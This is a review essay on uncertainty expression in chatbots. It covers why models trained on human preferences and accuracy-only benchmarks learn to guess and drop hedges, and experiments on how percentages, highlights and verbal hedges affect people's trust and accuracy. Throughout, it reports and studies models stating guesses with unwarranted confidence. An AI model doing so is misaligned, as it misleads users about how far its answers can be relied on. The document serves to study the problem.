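Zhou and colleagues tested the wording of nine 2023 models by giving them 284 four-option exam questions under 49 different sets of instructions, which produced about 125,000 answers. When the prompt contained only the question, very few answers included a hedge or a strengthener. The share was 5% according to the paper's text but 0% in its table of results. Asking the models to reason step by step raised the share to 16%, and asking them to state their certainty raised it to 65%. The low starting figure is surely due partly to the format, since multiple-choice questions encourage one-letter answers. All nine models are long out of date, and newer ones may behave differently.

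Asking for certainty helped only a little. Across all the prompts that went beyond the bare question, 20% of answers had strengtheners, such as "I'm certain", and 14% had hedges. Answers with strengtheners were correct more often than answers with hedges (53% against 32%, where guessing would give 25%), but a reader who trusted every strengthener would still have been wrong almost half the time.

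Zhou and colleagues trace the habit to reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common method for turning a raw language model into a chatbot. People choose the better of two replies, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and developers train the chatbot to write replies that the reward model scores highly. When asked about their certainty, models without this training used more hedges than strengtheners, while models with it mostly did the reverse.

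The researchers then tested a public reward model from the OpenAssistant project on replies to questions about capitals. Plain replies scored 4.03 on average, replies with strengtheners such as "I'm certain" scored 0.82, and replies with hedges scored −1.86. A chatbot trained on these scores would learn to favour plain answers and to avoid strengtheners and, even more, hedges. Because people in the first task relied on plain answers nearly as often as on strengtheners, this kind of training would steer a chatbot towards wording that readers treat as confident, whether or not the answer is right.

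One public reward model can't show how OpenAI, Anthropic or Meta trained their chatbots. Zhou and colleagues also gave it odd replies, which consisted of openings such as "I think it's" without the name of a capital city after them.

The human choices behind the reward model show the same pattern, but much more weakly. In four public datasets used to train it, hedges appeared in 5.02% of the replies that people rejected and 4.47% of those they chose. Zhou and colleagues call this a bias against uncertainty, but strengtheners were also slightly more common in rejected replies (2.95% against 2.72%), and in direct comparisons people preferred plain text to either kind of marker by about 9%. The data fit a mild preference for plain text at least as well as a dislike of uncertainty. They also can't show that people rejected replies because of the hedges, since replies with hedges may also have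 been less complete or more often wrong.

If the preference is real, developers could counter it by adding hedged replies to the training data or telling annotators about the bias, as Zhou and colleagues suggest. The researchers are warier of swapping the labels on existing comparisons, which might reduce overconfidence but could introduce biases that nobody has looked for.

The benchmarks that developers use to compare models also encourage guessing. Most mark each answer right or wrong and give "I don't know" the same zero as an error. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) point out in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that a model therefore can't lose points by guessing. A guess with a one-in-ten chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average, while "I don't know" earns none. Of the ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for admitting ignorance. The tenth gave partial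 credit, but its grading scale suggested that a passable reply with invented details might still score higher.

Kalai and colleagues want test-makers to state a confidence threshold *t* in the instructions and deduct *t*/(1 − *t*) points for each error. At a threshold of 75%, the deduction is 3 points, so a model that is right with probability *p* can expect *p* − 3(1 − *p*) points from answering. This is positive only if *p* is above 0.75, and below that the model does better to say "I don't know".

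Under current scoring rules, a model can score lower for admitting that it is unsure. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, tested four leading models on 4,326 short factual questions. They had each model answer twice and say "I don't know" if its two answers were inconsistent. All four made fewer errors but also gave fewer correct answers, so a developer who went by accuracy alone would reject the change. On the same questions, OpenAI's o4-mini was slightly more accurate than GPT-5-mini, even though it answered nearly everything and was wrong more than three-quarters of the time. GPT-5-mini made many fewer errors because it often declined to answer.

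This argument explains why a model would guess, but it explains less well why the model would leave out a hedge. On a multiple-choice test, "I'm not sure, but B" should earn the same point as "B" if B is correct, so the scoring neither rewards nor penalises the hedge. The 2025 paper by Kalai and colleagues mentions hedging as one way to signal uncertainty, but it analyses only what a model says, not how it words it. If both accounts are right, benchmarks encourage models to guess, and training on human preferences then favours stating the guess without a hedge.

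## The case that shown confidence can make matters worse

Showing people how sure a chatbot is could keep them from taking plain answers as confident ones, but it may reassure them more than it warns them, especially when the confidence cues are numbers or highlights. A wrong answer with "95%" beside it could be more convincing than the same answer alone. If a chatbot highlights three doubtful words in a paragraph, readers may assume that the rest is correct. People could also study a detailed breakdown of the uncertainty instead of checking a second source.

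### A percentage beside the answer

Sun, Li and colleagues tested confidence stated as percentages in *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias*. They made yes-or-no questions by applying rules of logic to facts from Wikidata, a public database. For instance, they derived the statement that Richard Brautigan influenced the novelist Haruki Murakami from an entry that lists Brautigan as an influence on Murakami. The questions were unlikely to have appeared in the models' training data, so the models had to reason their way to an answer.

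Each of the 1,161 people in the analysis answered ten questions and estimated the probability that each answer was correct. The payment rule rewarded honest estimates. For one question, the computer drew a random percentage. When a participant's stated confidence was higher than the draw, they won a prize if their answer was correct. Otherwise, they won the prize with a probability equal to the draw. Anyone who overstated their confidence would sometimes bet on their own answer when the draw offered better odds.

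The three groups then revised their answers and estimates. The model's answer came from GPT-4o, o1 or Llama 3.1. Overconfidence is average confidence minus the percentage of correct answers.

| What participants saw before revising | Correct answers, before and after | Average confidence, before and after | Overconfidence, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 64.8%, 65.2% | 68.1%, 69.2% | 3.3, 4.0 points |
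| Model's answer | 63.0%, 69.0% | 66.7%, 77.7% | 3.7, 8.7 points |
| Model's answer and its stated confidence | 62.4%, 69.9% | 68.5%, 84.5% | 6.1, 14.6 points |

Adding a confidence percentage to the model's answer made people surer without making them measurably more accurate. Compared with people who saw neither, those who saw only the answer were 5.6 percentage points more accurate and those who saw both were 7.1 points more accurate, a difference small enough to be chance. Overconfidence rose by 4.2 points with the answer alone and by 7.6 with both, a significant difference (p = 0.011).

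The effect was strongest among people whose initial confidence in their own answer was below the median. For them, seeing the model's answer with its confidence percentage raised accuracy by 11.9 points and overconfidence by 14.1 points. People who started out more confident barely changed on either measure. People mostly turn to chatbots when they are unsure, so the less confident group is probably closer to a chatbot's usual users.

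#### Why "85%" failed as a warning

The models were wrong far more often than their percentages implied. When they stated a confidence of 90% or less, they were right only about half the time, no better than guessing on a yes-or-no question. Above 90%, they were right nearly 80% of the time. Sun and colleagues estimated the effects separately for answers with a stated confidence of 80% to 90% and for those above 90%:

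| Model's stated confidence | What participants saw | Change in accuracy | Change in overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% to 90% | Answer only | −3.3 points | +13.3 points |
| 80% to 90% | Answer and percentage | −2.8 points | +16.0 points |
| Above 90% | Answer only | +10.3 points | −0.5 points |
| Above 90% | Answer and percentage | +12.5 points | +4.1 points |

Answers in the lower range made people much more confident but not more accurate (the small falls in accuracy were not significant). A figure such as 85% should have warned participants, since the answers shown with it were right little more than half the time. But 85% sounds high, and participants had no way of knowing how often those answers were wrong.

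But seeing a model agree or disagree with them was enough to cause most of this harm. People who saw the same answers without a percentage became overconfident by 13.3 points, compared with 16.0 for those who saw it. The percentage did not undo that effect and may have added a little to it.

The table doesn't support Sun and colleagues' further suggestion that the percentages helped participants tell reliable answers from unreliable ones. They base this on accuracy rising only when the model's confidence was high, but accuracy followed almost the same pattern among people who never saw a percentage, because the high-confidence answers were more often right.

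The experiment has a clear advantage over those with planted errors, because both the mistakes and the stated confidence were the models' own. The drawback is that the models almost never expressed serious doubt. Their stated confidence was at least 80% in about 95% of cases, so the results can't show how people would react to an answer marked "40%".

#### What the extra confidence costs

Sun and colleagues measured accuracy and confidence but did not report how often people accepted the models' wrong answers. Overconfidence still matters, because someone who feels sure has less reason to check and may stake more on being right. In Sun and colleagues' simple model of this, a person puts effort *e*, at a cost *c*(*e*), into a project that pays π*e* if their answer is correct and nothing if it isn't. The answer is correct with probability *p*, but the person believes the probability is *p*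 + *b*, where *b* is their overconfidence. They add effort until its marginal cost *c*′(*e*) equals π(*p* + *b*), which is too much effort whenever *b* is above zero.

If π is 1 and the cost is *e*²/2, the person chooses an effort of *p* + *b*, and the expected return is *p*(*p* + *b*) − (*p* + *b*)²/2, which simplifies to (*p*² − *b*²)/2. With the final figures from the first table, the expected return is 0.212 for people who saw nothing and 0.234 for both of the other groups. On these assumptions, seeing the model's answer raised the expected return, but seeing the percentage beside it didn't raise it any further. The result depends on how steeply effort rises with confidence. Sun and colleagues show that if the rise is steep enough, the extra overconfidence can wipe out the whole gain in accuracy.

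### Uncertainty for the whole answer, each step or each word

A single percentage doesn't show which part of a long answer is doubtful. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang tested whether more detail helps. They gave 192 people in the United States, nearly all of them graduates, eight yes-or-no medical questions, including the one about spironolactone and acne. GPT-4o-mini wrote the answers, half of which were wrong. Everyone read the same text, with links below it and a search panel at the side.

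One group of 48 saw no information about uncertainty. A second group saw a bar under the text with a figure such as "Uncertainty: 55.0%". A third saw a diagram that connected the main claim to arguments for and against it, each with its own percentage. The fourth group saw red shading on individual words, which was darker where the model's uncertainty was higher.

Each word's uncertainty score came from the probability the model assigned to it while writing, so a word with a probability of 70% had an uncertainty of 30%. This measures how predictable the word was, not how likely the claim is to be true. A word in a true sentence can get a high uncertainty score because the model split the probability between "drug" and "medication", while every word in a false sentence can get a low one.

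| Uncertainty display | Agreement with wrong answers | Agreement with correct answers | Correct final answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.7% | 82.7% | 65.7% |
| Whole answer | 55.1% | 76.6% | 61.7% |
| Each reasoning step | 51.9% | 82.0% | 64.6% |
| Each word | 57.3% | 88.6% | 64.8% |

Shading individual words raised overall agreement with the answers from 67.4% to 73.0%. Agreement rose almost as much for wrong answers (5.6 points) as for correct ones (5.9), so people became more willing to accept both and no better at telling correct answers from wrong ones. None of the displays changed accuracy significantly.

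Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that word-level cues reassure readers about individual words, which makes them more likely to accept the whole answer. That would make sense if readers assumed the unshaded words had been checked. Some participants called the shading an "attention guide", while others called it "visual noise".

The evidence that highlights increase agreement is modest. The result barely reached the usual threshold for statistical significance, in an experiment that compared three displays on many outcomes. In the LSAT experiment by Bo and colleagues, highlights instead made people better at resisting wrong advice. The effect may depend on the task or on which words are highlighted.

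#### Less checking outside the chatbot

The step-by-step diagram left agreement unchanged but reduced checking. People who saw it clicked a link on an estimated 31.8% of questions, compared with 55.7% in the group without a display, and searched the web on 24.7%, compared with 34.2%. One participant saw no need to verify because the AI had already summarised the key information.

Searching less could be dangerous if a skipped search would have exposed an error, but the experiment didn't detect such harm. Accuracy was only 1.1 points lower than in the group without a display. This is only weakly reassuring, because a 9.5-point drop in searching could have changed accuracy only slightly. Even if every search raised the chance of a correct answer by 20 points, the expected loss would be about 2 points, far too small to detect with 48 people in each group. Searching also didn't always help. One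 participant reported checking carefully on the web and feeling very confident, but got only half of the questions right.

The three displays differed in more than their level of detail. One was a bar, one a diagram and one a pattern of shading. The bar and the diagram also used uncertainty that the model had stated when asked, while the shading used the probabilities of words. Villavicencio and colleagues defend this by saying that each level of detail needs its own method in practice. But the experiment therefore compares three particular designs, and can't show that finer detail itself makes people check less or agree more.

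### Medical advice in a tentative tone

Denecke and Gabarron (2026), in *But it sounded confident*, studied hedging in the wording of answers, rather than added numbers or highlights, and found little sign that wording mattered. They showed 115 people, mostly in Germany, the United Kingdom and Switzerland, 15 short exchanges in which a chatbot gave medical advice, three each on chest pain, a rash, a headache with visual disturbance, heartburn and a child's fever. Participants rated on a seven-point scale how confident the chatbot sounded and whether they would follow its advice.

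The ratings below are simple averages of the published figures for the individual exchanges:

| Type of advice | Number of exchanges | "Sounds confident" | "I would follow the advice" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, confident tone | 5 | 5.39 | 5.10 |
| Correct, tentative tone | 5 | 5.33 | 5.16 |
| Wrong, confident tone | 3 | 4.01 | 2.62 |
| Wrong, tentative tone | 2 | 4.10 | 3.73 |

Participants thought the tentative answers sounded about as confident as the confident ones. They were also 1.1 points more willing to follow wrong advice when its tone was tentative. Taken at face value, this suggests that a hedge can make an error more persuasive.

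The content of the advice is a better explanation. One of the confident errors was "That's nothing to worry about—just ignore it. Heartburn is never dangerous." One of the tentative errors attributed a headache with visual disturbance to eye strain or dehydration, and recommended rest and water. The first is obviously reckless, but the second is advice a sensible friend might give, so people could easily have preferred it whatever its tone.

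To separate the effect of tone from that of content, researchers need to show the same advice in both tones. Denecke and Gabarron varied accuracy, tone and the presence of a disclaimer, which allows eight versions for each health problem and 40 in all, but they used only 15. Each health problem had only one wrong answer, so no error appeared in both a confident and a tentative version.

They also showed everyone the exchanges in the same order, with the tentative errors second and eighth and the confident ones fifth, eleventh and fourteenth. If people grew more critical as they went along, the confident errors would have received harsher ratings for that reason alone. Denecke and Gabarron's statistical tests for tone don't rule this out, because they compare how confident an answer sounded with how willing people were to follow it, rather than comparing tentative answers with confident ones.

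It is also unclear how much the tones differed. An AI tool wrote the exchanges, and the researchers did not check beforehand that readers could notice a difference. One answer in the confident set warned that the symptoms "could be a heart attack", while the tentative answer about the headache said it was "probably just eye strain". Both answers express doubt, and the second sounds more like reassurance than a warning. The wording of the disclaimers also varied between exchanges, and people's willingness to seek a second opinion ranged widely both with and without them.

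Denecke and Gabarron acknowledge most of these limits and call their analysis exploratory. Their results are equally compatible with tone having no effect and with differences in content hiding a real one. They still conclude that subtle wording is too weak a signal, and recommend explicit indicators such as probability ranges. The experiment by Sun and colleagues gives reason for caution about that advice, because an explicit probability made people more overconfident.

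### Whether the fault lies with the numbers

Defenders of hedging can reply that these experiments are evidence against overconfident numbers and particular displays, not against telling people that an answer is doubtful. This reply is convincing for the percentages that Sun and colleagues showed, because "95%" expresses high confidence, even "85%" sounds like an endorsement, and no participant saw anything like "I'm not sure".

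The same percentages could have produced useful hedges. If the chatbot had hidden the number and said "I'm not sure" whenever its confidence was 90% or less, then, going by the published accuracy figures, it would have hedged on about 56% of the wrong answers and 27% of the correct ones. Such a hedge would be far from perfect, but much better than chance. The percentages contained this information, but in a form that looked reassuring. The experiment did not test whether people would have used the hedge well.

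Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that overconfident estimates may explain why their displays did not improve accuracy. This is less convincing for the uncertainty bar, which was hardly overconfident on the wrong answers. It showed an uncertainty of 87%, 75%, 55% and 42% on the four errors, compared with 21% and 7% on the correct answers about jock itch and shingles, although another correct answer, about an eye condition, showed 52%. These are roughly the warnings a chatbot ought to give. Even so, people accepted an estimated 55.1% of the errors with the bar and 51.7% without it. The gap is wider in the paper's separate breakdown by correctness, at 56.3% with the bar and 47.2% without it.

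Some participants may have read the bar backwards. People are used to percentages that show how sure something is, and "Uncertainty: 87%" reverses that scale. Anyone who read it as 87% certainty would trust the worst answers most and doubt the answer about shingles. Consistent with this, people who saw the bar were on average more confident in the AI's wrong answers than the group without a display (3.09 against 2.80 out of 5) and less confident in its correct answers (3.91 against 4.20).

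This explanation is speculative, because the effect of the AI's correctness on agreement did not differ significantly between the groups. At least some people also read the bar correctly. One participant described having to "really dig" when the figure was around 50%, and the group reported searching the internet more often when the AI was wrong than when it was right. Results for each question would help test the explanation, since a backwards reading should raise agreement most on the answer marked 87%.

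Another possibility is that the bar contradicted the text above it. The answer about spironolactone stated flatly that the FDA had approved the drug for acne, and cited clinical evidence and regulatory endorsement, but the bar below it showed "Uncertainty: 55.0%". In the medical experiment by Kim and colleagues, people accepted fewer errors when answers had first-person hedges, and those hedges came before the claim.

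The two experiments used similar tasks and shared some questions, but the answers came from different models and the participants differed too, so this contrast does not isolate the effect of using words rather than numbers. In the later experiment, the group without a display already accepted only about half of the errors, roughly the same share as the group shown first-person hedges in the earlier one. Cues make less difference to people who are already sceptical, and Villavicencio and colleagues found that many of their participants knew that chatbots make things up and checked answers without being prompted.

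Expressing doubt in words may work better than using numbers. *U-Lens* (2026), a project on helping people manage uncertainty in long chatbot answers, notes that users already get information from chatbots through language, so doubt expressed in words may be intuitive to interpret. It also cites earlier findings that such wording can change trust, reliance and agreement, though these findings don't establish that words work better than numbers.

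A direct test would take one set of wrong answers and randomly show each with no expression of doubt, with a hedge, or with a percentage that expresses the same degree of doubt as the hedge. Researchers would first have to ask people what percentage they take "I'm not sure" to mean. Otherwise, a difference between the groups might only mean that one cue expressed more doubt than the other. They would also need to put both cues in the same place, preferably before the answer, and include correct answers to check whether the more effective warning simply makes people reject everything.

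## Whether hedging costs trust and use

Hedging can protect people only if they keep using the chatbot. If it drives them to a rival that always sounds sure, they will encounter the same kinds of errors without warning, and the company that added the hedges will lose customers.

In *Why OpenAI's solution to AI hallucinations would kill ChatGPT tomorrow* (2025), an article for The Conversation, Wei Xing of the University of Sheffield argues that users accustomed to confident answers would soon leave ChatGPT if it answered "I don't know" to even 30% of questions. He was responding to the proposal by Kalai and colleagues to stop penalising models for expressing uncertainty. He draws on an air-quality project he works on, where people engaged less with readings flagged as uncertain than with confident ones, even when the confident ones were wrong.

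Xing's claim about ChatGPT is a prediction about a chatbot that declines to answer. A user who reads "I'm not sure, but it seems like X" still gets an answer. The annotators whose choices train chatbots seem to slightly prefer answers without hedges, but preferring one of two replies doesn't show that users would abandon a chatbot that hedges.

### Three things called trust

Researchers use "trust" to mean at least three things: confidence in a single answer, belief that the system is competent and honest, and willingness to use it. A hedge could lower one without affecting the others. In the medical experiment, Kim and colleagues measured all three on five-point scales. Participants rated their confidence in each answer during the task, then rated the other two in a questionnaire at the end.

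| Average rating (1 to 5) | Plain answers | First-person hedges | General hedges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence in the chatbot's answers | 3.95 | 3.66 | 3.80 |
| Belief that the system is trustworthy | 3.90 | 3.86 | 4.00 |
| Willingness to use the system | 3.25 | 2.91 | 3.36 |

First-person hedges significantly lowered confidence in the answers and willingness to use the system. Willingness fell by 0.34 points, about a third of a standard deviation, which is a noticeable but moderate drop. General hedges did not significantly lower confidence or willingness, and beliefs about trustworthiness did not differ significantly between any of the groups.

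Hedging lowered people's confidence mostly in the hedged answers themselves, as a warning should. In the first-person group, average confidence was 3.44 for hedged answers and 3.88 for unhedged ones, close to the plain group's 3.95. In the general group, the averages were 3.65 and 3.95. People's confidence in their own final answers was about the same in all three groups (4.30 with plain answers, 4.34 with first-person hedges and 4.27 with general ones).

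The similar trustworthiness scores may hide opposite changes in perceived competence and honesty. Kim and colleagues averaged ratings of six statements, two each on competence, honesty and good intentions. The competence statements averaged 3.77 with first-person hedges ("I'm not sure") and 3.99 with both plain answers and general hedges ("It's not clear"). The honesty statements averaged 3.63 with plain answers, 3.73 with first-person hedges and 3.88 with general hedges. First-person hedges may therefore make a chatbot seem less competent but slightly more honest, while general hedges may make it seem more honest without making it seem less competent. However, the researchers did not test these statements separately, and differences of 0.1 or 0.2 could easily be chance.

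Willingness to use the system is most relevant to whether hedging makes people abandon it, but the questionnaire measured it only indirectly. Its four statements covered whether people would feel comfortable depending on the system's information for an important question, would act on it, would use it without hesitation, and could "always rely" on the system to find information. None covered whether they would use the system again. With first-person hedges, comfort with acting on the information fell least, from 3.47 to 3.30. Agreement with the "always rely" statement fell most, from 3.46 to 2.97, but people can stop believing they can always rely on a chatbot and still keep using it.

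### Too many hedges, or the wrong kind

Both hedge groups saw hedges on half of all answers, far more than most people would expect from a useful product. One participant in the first-person group complained that the system was "very non-committal in its answers". A chatbot that hedged one answer in twenty might not seem that way, so part of the loss of trust and use may come from how often the system hedged.

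Frequency can't be the whole explanation, however. General hedges appeared just as often, and people who saw them were, if anything, slightly more willing to use the system than those who saw plain answers. Reading "I'm not sure" four times in eight answers suggests that the source is weak, whereas reading "It's not clear" four times suggests that the questions are hard. Participants' written explanations reflected this difference. Testing the effect of frequency would require showing some people fewer hedges, which this experiment did not do.

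Gaertig and Simmons (2018) had already drawn a similar distinction for human advisers in *Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?* In a series of studies, people received advice about an uncertain event and then made their own forecast. They thought less of advisers who said they were "not sure" than of confident ones. But they did not rate advisers lower for giving a range of outcomes, giving a probability, or saying that one result was more likely than another. When people had to choose between two advisers, they more often picked the one whose advice was uncertain. Gaertig and Simmons conclude that advisers benefit from speaking confidently but not from false certainty.

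This fits the medical results well. When an adviser confidently says the chance of rain is 60%, the listener attributes the uncertainty to the weather rather than to the adviser. Saying "It's not clear" similarly attributes the doubt to the evidence. But the participants in those studies were forecasting events that nobody could know for certain, whereas anyone can look up whether the FDA has approved spironolactone for acne. A user might forgive a chatbot for being unsure who will win a match but still rate it lower for failing to find a published fact.

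General hedges lowered agreement with the answers containing them without lowering trust, so they look like the better choice for a developer who fears losing users. But "I'm not sure" may prevent errors by making people warier of the whole chatbot. If so, a developer can't keep that benefit without also making people less willing to depend on the chatbot.

### Whether moderate uncertainty is best

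Xu, Song and Lee (2025), in *Confronting verbalized uncertainty*, found that people trusted a language model most when it expressed medium uncertainty, rather than low or high. They had 156 people play Codenames, a game of guessing words from clues, with advice from a model, and varied both the accuracy of the advice and the uncertainty in its wording. Medium uncertainty also led to the highest satisfaction and the best performance in the game. All three results held whether the advice was more or less accurate.

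This result doesn't settle whether a chatbot should hedge, because Xu and colleagues' summary of the project describes medium uncertainty only as "expressed in plain text". If that means a mild hedge, the result favours mild hedges over certainty. If it means an answer with no marker at all, plain answers won more trust than either strengtheners or hedges, which would suggest that both hedging and sounding certain reduce trust.

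The groups were also small, with about 26 people in each of the six combinations of accuracy (two levels) and uncertainty (three levels). The gain in performance needs explaining too, because if a group hears the same degree of uncertainty throughout, its players can't use the wording to tell which pieces of advice are bad. Perhaps medium uncertainty led people to think about the advice without dismissing it. Xu and colleagues recommend balanced wording, but they put accuracy first, especially when the task is difficult or the AI is weak.

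Later work has overstated these results. *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025) cites both experiments to support the claim that reliable expressions of uncertainty can increase trust, satisfaction and accuracy. But in the medical experiment, first-person hedges lowered willingness to use the system, and the hedges weren't reliable because the researchers placed them at random.

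There is better evidence that sounding authoritative increases trust. In *Empowering Calibrated (Dis-)Trust in Conversational Agents*, Metzger, Miller and colleagues (2024) found that warning people beforehand that a chatbot might give faulty information did not change how much they trusted it, but that an authoritative style of speaking increased their trust. People who trusted the chatbot more also had more favourable attitudes towards the subject of the conversation afterwards.

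This partly supports Xing, because it suggests that a company can gain trust by making its chatbot sound more certain. It also means that a company can add a general disclaimer without losing much trust, but the disclaimer is a poor precaution for users, because one that doesn't lower trust probably isn't making people more careful.

### When a fall in trust is an improvement

Defenders of hedging can reply that people should trust a chatbot less when it is often wrong. The chatbot in the medical experiment was no more accurate than chance, yet people who saw answers without hedges gave it 4.06 out of 5 for being "competent and effective in answering questions". Every group trusted it far too much, though the group that saw first-person hedges did so the least.

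The reply holds for that experiment but may not hold for an accurate chatbot. People who stop depending on a system that is right 95% of the time may turn to something worse. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that a loss of trust may be undesirable where people already trust AI too little.

A related experiment shows that trusting a chatbot can do little for people's accuracy when its advice is no better than their own judgment. Colombatto, Birch and Fleming (2025), in *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models*, asked 410 people which of two countries had the larger or smaller population, then offered them advice labelled as ChatGPT's. The advice actually came from earlier participants' choices and was right 62.5% of the time, compared with 62.7% for the participants' own first answers. When the advice contradicted them, participants switched 58.3% of the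 time. Their final accuracy was 63.1%, which was not a significant improvement.

When a person and an adviser disagree on a question with two options, one of them must be right. The participants and the advice were about equally accurate overall, so each was right in about half of the disagreements, and switching was about as likely to help as to hurt. Nobody in this experiment saw a hedge, but one that halved the rate of switching would have barely changed the participants' accuracy.

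Whether a fall in use harms people depends on what they do instead. Suppose people answer a share *a* of questions correctly without a chatbot, *b* with plain answers and *h* with hedged ones, and that hedging makes them stop using the chatbot for a share *u* of their questions. Their average accuracy with the hedging chatbot is *a* + (1 − *u*)(*h* − *a*). If both versions of the chatbot help, people are more accurate on average with the hedging one as long as *u* is less than (*h* − *b*)/(*h* − *a*).

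If *a* is 70%, *b* is 80% and *h* is 83%, people could take 23% of their questions elsewhere before hedging did more harm than good. In the medical experiment, people did slightly better without the chatbot than with it, even when it used first-person hedges, so on those figures they would have benefited slightly if hedging had led them to stop using it. The calculation ignores time and convenience, which are a large part of why people use chatbots.

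A company loses business whenever a user leaves, even if that user is better off leaving, and it benefits only indirectly when people avoid errors. This is the most convincing part of the commercial argument against hedging, and it holds even if users are wrong about which chatbot serves them better.

Confident errors can also reduce trust in a company if users discover them. In the games with Marvin, the invented assistant, five confident errors seem to have made people doubt its later correct answers. Kim and colleagues also cite an experiment by Radensky and colleagues with a conversational music recommender, in which accurate signals of confidence increased trust the most without encouraging overreliance. People can quickly tell whether they like a song, but someone who asks about a drug approval may never learn that the answer was wrong, in which case the error doesn't hurt the chatbot's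 reputation.

### Measuring what people do next

Trust ratings are a useful but rough guide to behaviour. Colombatto and colleagues asked participants how much they trusted ChatGPT's advice on the population questions. Their ratings correlated at 0.58 with how often they had followed the advice, so stated trust accounts for about a third of the variation in how often people followed it. Trust in ChatGPT's advice in general correlated at 0.41 and accounts for about a sixth.

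Trust ratings and behaviour can even move in different directions. People who thought ChatGPT more likely to be conscious said they trusted it more in general (a correlation of 0.25), but if anything they followed its advice slightly less often (−0.10, though a Bayesian analysis of this correlation was inconclusive). Hedging could likewise lower trust ratings without changing how people use a chatbot, or make people use it less while their ratings stay the same.

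A company could settle the question by randomly assigning its users to versions of one chatbot that give the same answers with different wording. One version would never hedge, one would hedge the least certain answers in the first person, and one would hedge the same answers in general terms. Further versions could hedge more or less often. The company would count how many people came back over several months and how many factual questions they asked.

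Testing whether hedging makes people less likely to return to a chatbot would take many users. If 60% of people given plain answers returned the following month, a company would need about 9,500 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 58% among those given hedged answers. Most university laboratories could not recruit that many people, but they would be a small share of the users of a product with millions.

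Researchers with smaller budgets could let people try two chatbots that give identical answers, except that one hedges, and then choose which to use for more questions with money at stake. The researchers would tell half of the participants which answers were wrong before they choose. If people prefer the chatbot that doesn't hedge only when they haven't been told about its errors, the commercial pressure against hedging comes from users not knowing about the errors, and feedback might remove it. If they still prefer it after seeing its errors, Xing's worry is much more serious.

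Either test should also record which questions people take elsewhere. Hedging would be a success if people stopped using the chatbot mainly for questions it gets wrong, even if the company's total use fell. An equal drop on questions it answers well would harm users, and the researchers would need to know where those users went and whether they found better answers there.

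## Whether hedges spare correct answers

Hedges might lead people to reject more errors while still accepting correct answers, or they might lead people to reject more of both. A useful chatbot is right far more often than it is wrong, so even a small drop in how often people accept correct answers could outweigh a large drop in how often they accept errors.

### Correct answers in the medical experiment

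In the medical experiment by Kim and colleagues, people accepted fewer errors when the chatbot hedged. The results for its correct answers depend on the comparison:

| Group | Accepted correct answers, all | Without a hedge | With a hedge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain answers | 88.5% | 88.5% | (no hedges shown) |
| First-person hedges | 90.2% | 92.2% or 92.9% | 89.2% |
| General hedges | 88.7% | 94.8% | 83.1% |

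(The paper's text gives 92.2% and the description of its chart gives 92.9%.)

The groups that saw hedges accepted correct answers at least as often as the group that saw plain answers. But within each of those groups, people accepted hedged correct answers less often than unhedged ones, by 3 to 4 points in the first-person group and 11.7 points in the general group.

Both results can be true because the baselines differ. The baseline in the first comparison is plain answers from a chatbot that never hedges. In the second, it is unhedged answers from a chatbot that hedges half the time, which people accepted more readily. For correct answers without a hedge, acceptance was 6.3 points higher in the general group than in the plain group. For correct answers with a hedge, it was 5.4 points lower. Half of the answers had hedges, so the two effects nearly cancelled out.

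This is likely because once a chatbot has hedged a few times, people take an unhedged answer as a sign of confidence. One participant wrote, "If the AI seemed confident I assumed he was correct most of the time." People in the first-person group accepted hedged correct answers about as often as the plain group accepted plain ones. The drop within the first-person group therefore comes more from extra trust in unhedged answers than from less trust in hedged ones.

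These estimates are exploratory, and each is based on about 185 answers. If we treat the answers as independent, the drop in the first-person group is about the size of its standard error and could easily be chance, while the drop in the general group is more than three times its standard error. The comparison between groups is also too imprecise to rule out a small loss on correct answers, since the 95% interval for first-person hedges runs from a loss of about 2.6 points to a gain of about 6.

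In the medical experiment, overall accuracy rose significantly with first-person hedges. Poelitz and colleagues describe the experiment as showing that hedges reduced acceptance without improving accuracy, which is wrong for this main result but nearly right for the comparison within groups. In the group shown first-person hedges, accuracy was 73.6% on unhedged answers and 75.7% on hedged ones. In the group shown general hedges, it was 69.4% on unhedged answers and 70.3% on hedged ones. Neither difference was significant.

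### How often a chatbot must be wrong for a random hedge to pay

Suppose a share *e* of a chatbot's answers are wrong, and a developer adds a hedge to one answer at random. The hedge raises the reader's chance of ending up right by *g* if the answer is wrong and lowers it by *l* if the answer is correct. On average, the hedge changes the reader's accuracy by *eg* − (1 − *e*)*l*, so it helps only when *e* is greater than *l*/(*l* + *g*).

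The comparisons within groups supply both numbers:

| Hedge | Gain on wrong answers (*g*) | Loss on correct answers (*l*) | Break-even error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-person | 8.4 points | 3.0 or 3.7 points | 26% or 31% |
| General | 15.2 points | 11.7 points | 43% |

Both kinds of hedge did slightly more good than harm in the experiment because half of the answers were wrong. If only 10% were wrong, a randomly placed first-person hedge would lower accuracy on the hedged answer by about 2 points, and a general hedge by about 9.

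This calculation assumes that accepting an error is as bad as rejecting a correct answer. If accepting an error does *k* times as much harm, the break-even rate falls to *l*/(*l* + *kg*). If *k* is 5, which may be reasonable for some medical questions, the rate is 7% to 8% for first-person hedges and 13% for general ones.

The break-even rates are very rough. Allowing for sampling error, the rate for general hedges could be from about 23% to 64%. For first-person hedges, neither the gain nor the loss is clearly different from zero, so the rate could be almost anything.

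The formula also leaves out any effect that hedging some answers has on how people treat the unhedged ones. The comparison with the plain group includes that effect. In that comparison, first-person hedges raised accuracy by 14.8 points on wrong answers and 1.7 points on correct ones. On those figures, hedging half of the answers at random leads to higher accuracy than never hedging, whatever the error rate. The break-even rate applies only to whether a chatbot that already hedges should hedge one more answer.

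If a chatbot chooses which answers to hedge, *e* becomes the share of its hedged answers that are wrong. A chatbot that is wrong only 10% of the time could exceed the 43% mark if most of the answers it hedges are wrong.

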